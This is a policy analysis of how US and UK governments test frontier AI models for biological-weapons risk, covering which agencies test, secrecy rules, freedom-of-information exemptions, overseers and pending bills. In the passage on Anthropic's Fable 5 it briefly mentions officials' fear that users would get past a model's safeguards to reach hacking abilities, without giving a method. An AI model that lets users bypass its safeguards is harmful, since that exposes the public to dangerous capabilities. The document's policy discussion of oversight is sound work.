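| The May 2026 agreements | Capabilities that bear on national security, without naming biology | Yes |
| Agencies' general legal powers | Depends on the agency | Yes, if it has cleared staff and secure facilities |

An agency doesn't need a presidential order to test a model that a company volunteers. NNSA started testing Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25. Both of Trump's June documents expressly preserve agencies' legal powers. CAISSI can also contribute, because its tasks, as listed by NIST, include developing methods and conducting evaluations with the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. In one plausible arrangement, CAISSI obtains the model under its agreement with the developer,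 and the Energy Department hosts it in a secure facility where cleared biologists question it.

When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he withdrew the instruction to test but left agencies' permission to do so in place. The loss of the instruction still matters because the June documents gave agencies a long list of other AI tasks, most due within 30 to 120 days, and an official with a few cleared specialists and a limited budget will usually put work with a deadline first. An agency that tests under its general powers also has no published instruction to report biological results to the President, share them with CAISSI or consider how to stop other countries from mistaking the test for weapons work.

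Therefore, the government could probably arrange a classified biological test fairly quickly if an alarming model appeared. It is much less likely to be testing models routinely, as a warning system would require.

### Security agencies or a civilian centre?

The dispute over CAISI in June was partly about who should control testing. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security considerations to count for more. They had a reasonable case after Anthropic's Mythos model proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. A foreign government could use an assessment of such a model to learn what it can do and whether it is worth stealing. The NSA is used to keeping secrets and employs some of the country's best hackers, who know which computer systems matter most.

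The same case is weaker for biology. Intelligence agencies can contribute secret knowledge of past attackers, but the NSA's expertise is in codes and computers. A process run by the NSA would have to bring in most of its biologists from elsewhere, as NIST does, and would exclude the many who have no clearance.

A civilian centre can also share its findings with scientists and the public. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Some administration officials objected that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with companies.

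OpenAI clearly has an interest in a familiar tester that can't block a release. The company's support still matters, because access is voluntary and testers get little from companies that distrust them. A developer that expects security officials to call its model risky and delay it may withhold the model or offer only an ordinary version instead of one with reduced safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment regardless of who ran it.

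The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The federation proposes government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. It chose them for their experience in AI and cybersecurity, so a biological version of the scheme would need different assessors.

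The civilian centre's main weakness is its small budget. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two or three adequately sized uplift studies could use up most of that. Some people argue that working more closely with the White House would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, and the halt in publication gives some support to that fear.

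It would probably be better for a civilian agency to lead biological testing, with security agencies supplying intelligence and running the few tests that depend on it. Most biological testing requires no secret information, and the centre already has the agreements and the mandate. But it would also need a permanent director with enough standing to insist on publishing an unwelcome result, and the money to hire biologists, neither of which it had in November 2026.

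## Who checks assessments that the public cannot read

Suppose that in December 2026 a biologist at CAISSI spends a week testing an unreleased American model and concludes that it would seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer has run its own tests and disagrees. Either could easily be wrong, because both would be judging a real-world danger from question sets, written plans and perhaps a small uplift study.

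### A disagreement before release

CAISI would almost certainly tell the developer what it found, because that is much of the reason for testing before release. The biologist's superiors at NIST and the Commerce Department would presumably hear too. But no published order now requires the centre to tell anyone. NSM-25 did until President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Federal law requires the President to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is not clear that a standards agency's test of a model volunteered by its developer counts as one. The confidential testing framework might contain a rule for this situation, though the order behind it concerns hacking.

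California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer in this case would have to summarise its own reassuring assessment but not the government's alarming one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer would be unwise to cite the government's test as reassurance. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares three state laws, of which only Illinois's requires third-party audits.

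CAISSI can't stop a model's release, and Executive Order 14409 rules out using its testing framework as a licensing scheme. But the Commerce Department has shown it can get a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Officials feared that users would get past the model's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. SecureBio recounts that the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and that the company withdrew the model worldwide in response. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

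Officials could presumably try the same thing over biology. An export control restricts foreigners' access rather than release, but a company can hardly launch a public chatbot while excluding every foreign national. The weak point is the link between the test and the decision. CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in its department's decision on Fable, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In the invented case, the outcome might depend on whether CAISI's acting director could get the Commerce Secretary's attention before the launch.

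If the developer went ahead, the public might never learn of the disagreement. The developer could truthfully state in the system card that CAISI had tested the model without saying what CAISI found. The biologist could speak up, since federal law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But if the finding were classified, the law would protect a report to an inspector general or Congress but not one to a newspaper.

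### American overseers

Several bodies could find out about the disagreement afterwards if they knew to ask.

| Overseer | What it can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony from agencies and companies, by subpoena | The majority party controls subpoenas, the White House can claim executive privilege, and enforcement is slow |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Records from federal agencies, if necessary by suing | The executive can block some suits, including over intelligence records, and GAO has little power over a developer's private files |
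| Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments | Their own department's records, and documents from outsiders by subpoena | Some department heads, including the Defense Secretary, can halt an inquiry on national security grounds but must tell Congress |
| Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) | Reports and inspections on classification, and declassification of wrongly classified material | It oversees only classified information and certain controlled information, and agencies can appeal to the President |
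| Federal courts | Records an agency has wrongly withheld from a requester | The exemptions in the freedom-of-information law |

Congress has taken the most interest. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee about his company's biological testing. Committees have since asked about CAISI's silence and its budget, but none is publicly known to have obtained and assessed an unpublished biological result. GAO, the inspectors general and ISOO do not appear to have published a review of biological tests on frontier models. GAO's work on AI has mostly concerned how agencies use it.

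GAO is probably the best suited of these bodies to such a review. It has scientists and staff with security clearances, it can follow a test across several departments, and it has experience issuing a restricted report alongside a public version. Each inspector general can review only part of the testing. The Commerce inspector general covers CAISI, the Energy inspector general covers NNSA, and the Defense and NSA inspectors general cover the NSA. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including those for Energy and Defense, which may have made their successors more cautious.

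ISOO could check whether an official had properly classified the biologist's finding. But it has no authority over an unclassified finding that the centre chose not to publish, and it would not judge whether the biology was right.

### Asking for the results

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and sue if the agency refuses. Four of the Act's nine exemptions matter most for these assessments.

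Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified information. A judge may examine the documents in private, but judges usually defer to an official who plausibly explains how disclosure would cause harm. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as companies' answers to the survey under the Defense Production Act.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A red-team log handed over by a developer would easily meet this test. A score that CAISI worked out itself comes from the government, so officials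 could withhold it under this exemption only by arguing that it would reveal something the developer had supplied.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice given before a decision, so it would probably cover the biologist's memo while officials were considering it. To withhold a record under exemption 4 or 5, an agency must generally also foresee actual harm from disclosing it.

A requester would therefore have the best chance of obtaining a final, unclassified score for a model already on sale. Even then, the agency has 20 working days to reply and often takes longer. A lawsuit can last for years, so nobody might be using the model by the time any score is released. Agencies can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if admitting it would reveal a secret.

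### The British overseers

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can examine its work. The committee can call for witnesses and papers, but in practice it can't force a minister to hand over a document. In May 2024 it said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had failed to get access to some developers' models before release, and it asked the government to name any company that had refused. This scrutiny of access was useful but didn't cover the quality of the institute's biological tests.

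Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but its remit apparently doesn't extend to the UK institute. The committee that does cover the institute can't easily see its secrets. The Intelligence and Security Committee covers MI5, MI6, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and certain intelligence work in other departments, so it could look at biological testing indirectly if one of those agencies took part. Ministers can refuse it some sensitive information, and the Prime Minister can require it to remove passages that would harm the agencies' work.

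The National Audit Office has a legal right to see departments' documents and examines whether they spend public money well. It cannot question the merits of a policy, but it could ask how often the institute's findings had led a developer to change anything. Its 2024 report on AI covered departments' own use of the technology, and it does not appear to have examined the biological tests.

British information law gives officials several grounds for refusal:

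- Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers anything that the security agencies supplied or that relates to them, however strong the public interest in releasing it.
- Section 24 covers other information where secrecy is needed to safeguard national security.
- Section 41 covers information received from outside in legal confidence.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and anything likely to harm a company's commercial interests.

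Officials must weigh the public interest before relying on sections 24 and 43. Unlike its American counterpart, section 43 can cover a score that the institute produced itself if publication would hurt the developer. But a requester can argue that the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous result outweighs that harm, which isn't possible under the American exemption. The requester can take a refusal to the information regulator and then to a tribunal.

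Britain may be more useful as a check on American tests. If the UK institute tested the same model as the biologist at CAISI, its conclusion would be the closest thing to an independent second opinion. But the two governments don't have to compare their findings or say publicly whether they agree.

### Does secrecy make developers candid?

Officials defend confidentiality mainly by arguing that testing depends on trust. Developers share unreleased models, filter designs and lists of known weaknesses because they expect the government to keep them private, and they might share less if they feared that a bad result would appear in the press.

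An older version of the argument comes from the nuclear industry. American power companies voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on events at their plants, on condition that it keep them confidential. When a public interest group sued for the reports, a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them, partly because disclosure would put future cooperation at risk (*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992).

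The evidence from AI testing supports only part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers deeper access in 2025, after US AISI had published biological scores for their models by name, so publishing scores has evidently not stopped the two companies from cooperating.

But none of those results was bad enough to threaten a launch. Nobody knows how a developer would react if a government announced that the developer's new model posed too great a biological risk, which is when candour would matter most. Officials therefore have a fair point against publishing an alarming finding the day they reach it.

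Governments have a weaker case for withholding the rules of the testing framework, or test results for Chinese models that anyone can download. The argument for secrecy also doesn't justify keeping results from cleared overseers, since the nuclear companies' reports went to a regulator that had the power to act on them.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists have already tried expert review of a dangerous result. In 2011, a team in the Netherlands and another in Wisconsin submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The US government had helped fund the work, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts before publication.

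In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. Officials then struggled to find a practical and lawful way to give the full papers only to scientists and health agencies that needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and new information. It unanimously supported publishing the Wisconsin paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the main Dutch one. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

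The review worked well in some respects. People from outside the funding agency read the dangerous details, and the public learned what the board recommended, roughly why, and how divided it was. A 12 to 6 vote is much more informative than an announcement that a review was productive. But Michael Osterholm, a board member who had opposed publication, complained that the organisers of the second meeting had steered it towards a way out of the controversy.

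Two differences limit the precedent. The board took months, whereas the June 2026 order allows at most 30 days with an unreleased model. The scientists also wanted to publish, so somebody had to decide whether they should. When a government tester reaches an unwelcome conclusion about a model, the tester's superiors and the developer may both prefer not to publish it, and then nobody asks for a decision. A similar board for AI would need the power to start a review itself.

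### Demands for disclosure

On 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the President, made the first formal request for CAISI to resume publishing. His letter asked two White House officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, but he did not mention biology. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August lawmakers were criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

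On 9 September the Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 26 other organisations asked the President to release the testing framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

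The letter's demand is modest because it concerns the rules of testing, not the results. If the White House had agreed to it in full, the public would know how officials were supposed to handle the invented case, but not that it had happened. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law.

### Bills before Congress

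Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety by early December. The table shows the main proposals that could affect biological testing.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Require an NSA review before release, covering help with biological weapons | Introduced 10 November 2026; in two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require risk assessments, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced 23 July; under revision |
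| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Put the NIST centre into law | Approved in committee in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Introduced 23 July; in committee |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Create an Energy Department testing programme, with yearly updates to Congress | Not passed |
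| Anthropic's draft | Require independent evaluations and let a judge suspend a model | Shown to lawmakers by October |

The American AI Security Act deals most directly with the invented case. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with their safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer generally couldn't release the model without following its recommendations. But the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline, which could easily happen in biology because the NSA would have to borrow most of its experts.

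Other bills would not cover this case. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a reportable incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a frightening test result would not count. Anthropic's draft, which explicitly covers biological weapons, would require evaluators to report an "imminent" risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But an uplift study can't show that an attack is imminent, because it doesn't examine whether anyone is planning one. A developer could accept every figure in the biologist's report and still argue that the threshold for blocking a release had not been met.

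The bill to make the centre permanent has advanced the most smoothly. The House Science Committee backed it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress had allowed for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. A permanent centre would be harder for an administration to close, though permanence alone wouldn't require it to publish its assessments. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

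The annual defence authorisation act is the bill most likely to pass, but its AI provisions so far concern systems that the Pentagon uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that the 2026 act requires a framework for assessing those systems by June 2027 and the main assessments by January 2028. The criteria include performance and security but do not mention biological misuse. A Pentagon committee on advanced AI must also report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on matters including the threats from such AI, and its members could choose to cover biology.

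Drafts of the 2027 act included incident reporting within the department. In early December, negotiators expected to release the final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The additions described in that article concern chip exports. A separate Senate bill would create reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

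Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will control the committees and their subpoenas. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (290 and 67 if every member votes), so a testing law would need either the President's signature or many Republican votes. Committees can investigate tests already done without either, and may do so sooner.

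### Comparing the remedies

Cleared outside reviewers would help most in deciding whether the biologist or the developer was right. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes for assessing hacking tests have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Agencies would keep the final decision. Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but agencies could still ask a few cleared virologists for a second opinion. Their review would improve the decision but wouldn't inform the public.

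A classified report with a public summary would give the public some account of these assessments. The 2026 defence act requires something similar for autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon waives its usual policy on them, it must send Congress a written, unclassified notice within 30 days explaining why, and may put secrets in a classified annex. A biological version could state which model officials tested, whether they found it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the developer still plans to release it. Congress would have to receive it before the launch, because a notice 30 days afterward would be too late to affect the decision.

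Publishing assessments after a delay of about six months would address most of the worry about candour. It would also address much of the worry about telling attackers which model to use, because the company would probably have strengthened or replaced the model by then. The delay would not work for a model that people can download and keep. Delayed publication also gives no warning at the time, though it would let outsiders see whether officials' past judgments had been sensible.

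Each of these depends on officials' goodwill unless a law requires it. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested using the Defense Production Act to make developers report on biological and other weapons risks, which would revive part of Biden's scheme without new legislation. But those reports would go to the executive branch, the branch that needs checking. NSPM-11 likewise leaves accountability for the government's own AI with agency leaders and military commanders. Nguyen and Horowitz both argue in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress should keep a role, and Horowitz points out that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

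A short statutory duty would probably achieve the most for the least risk. If a government tester found that a model gave serious biological help, the agency would have to tell the relevant committees before release, record the developer's objections, and publish an unclassified summary within a fixed time, while the details could stay secret. In the invented case, the developer might still release the model, and might be right to, but at least one body outside the executive branch would know that a government biologist had advised against it.
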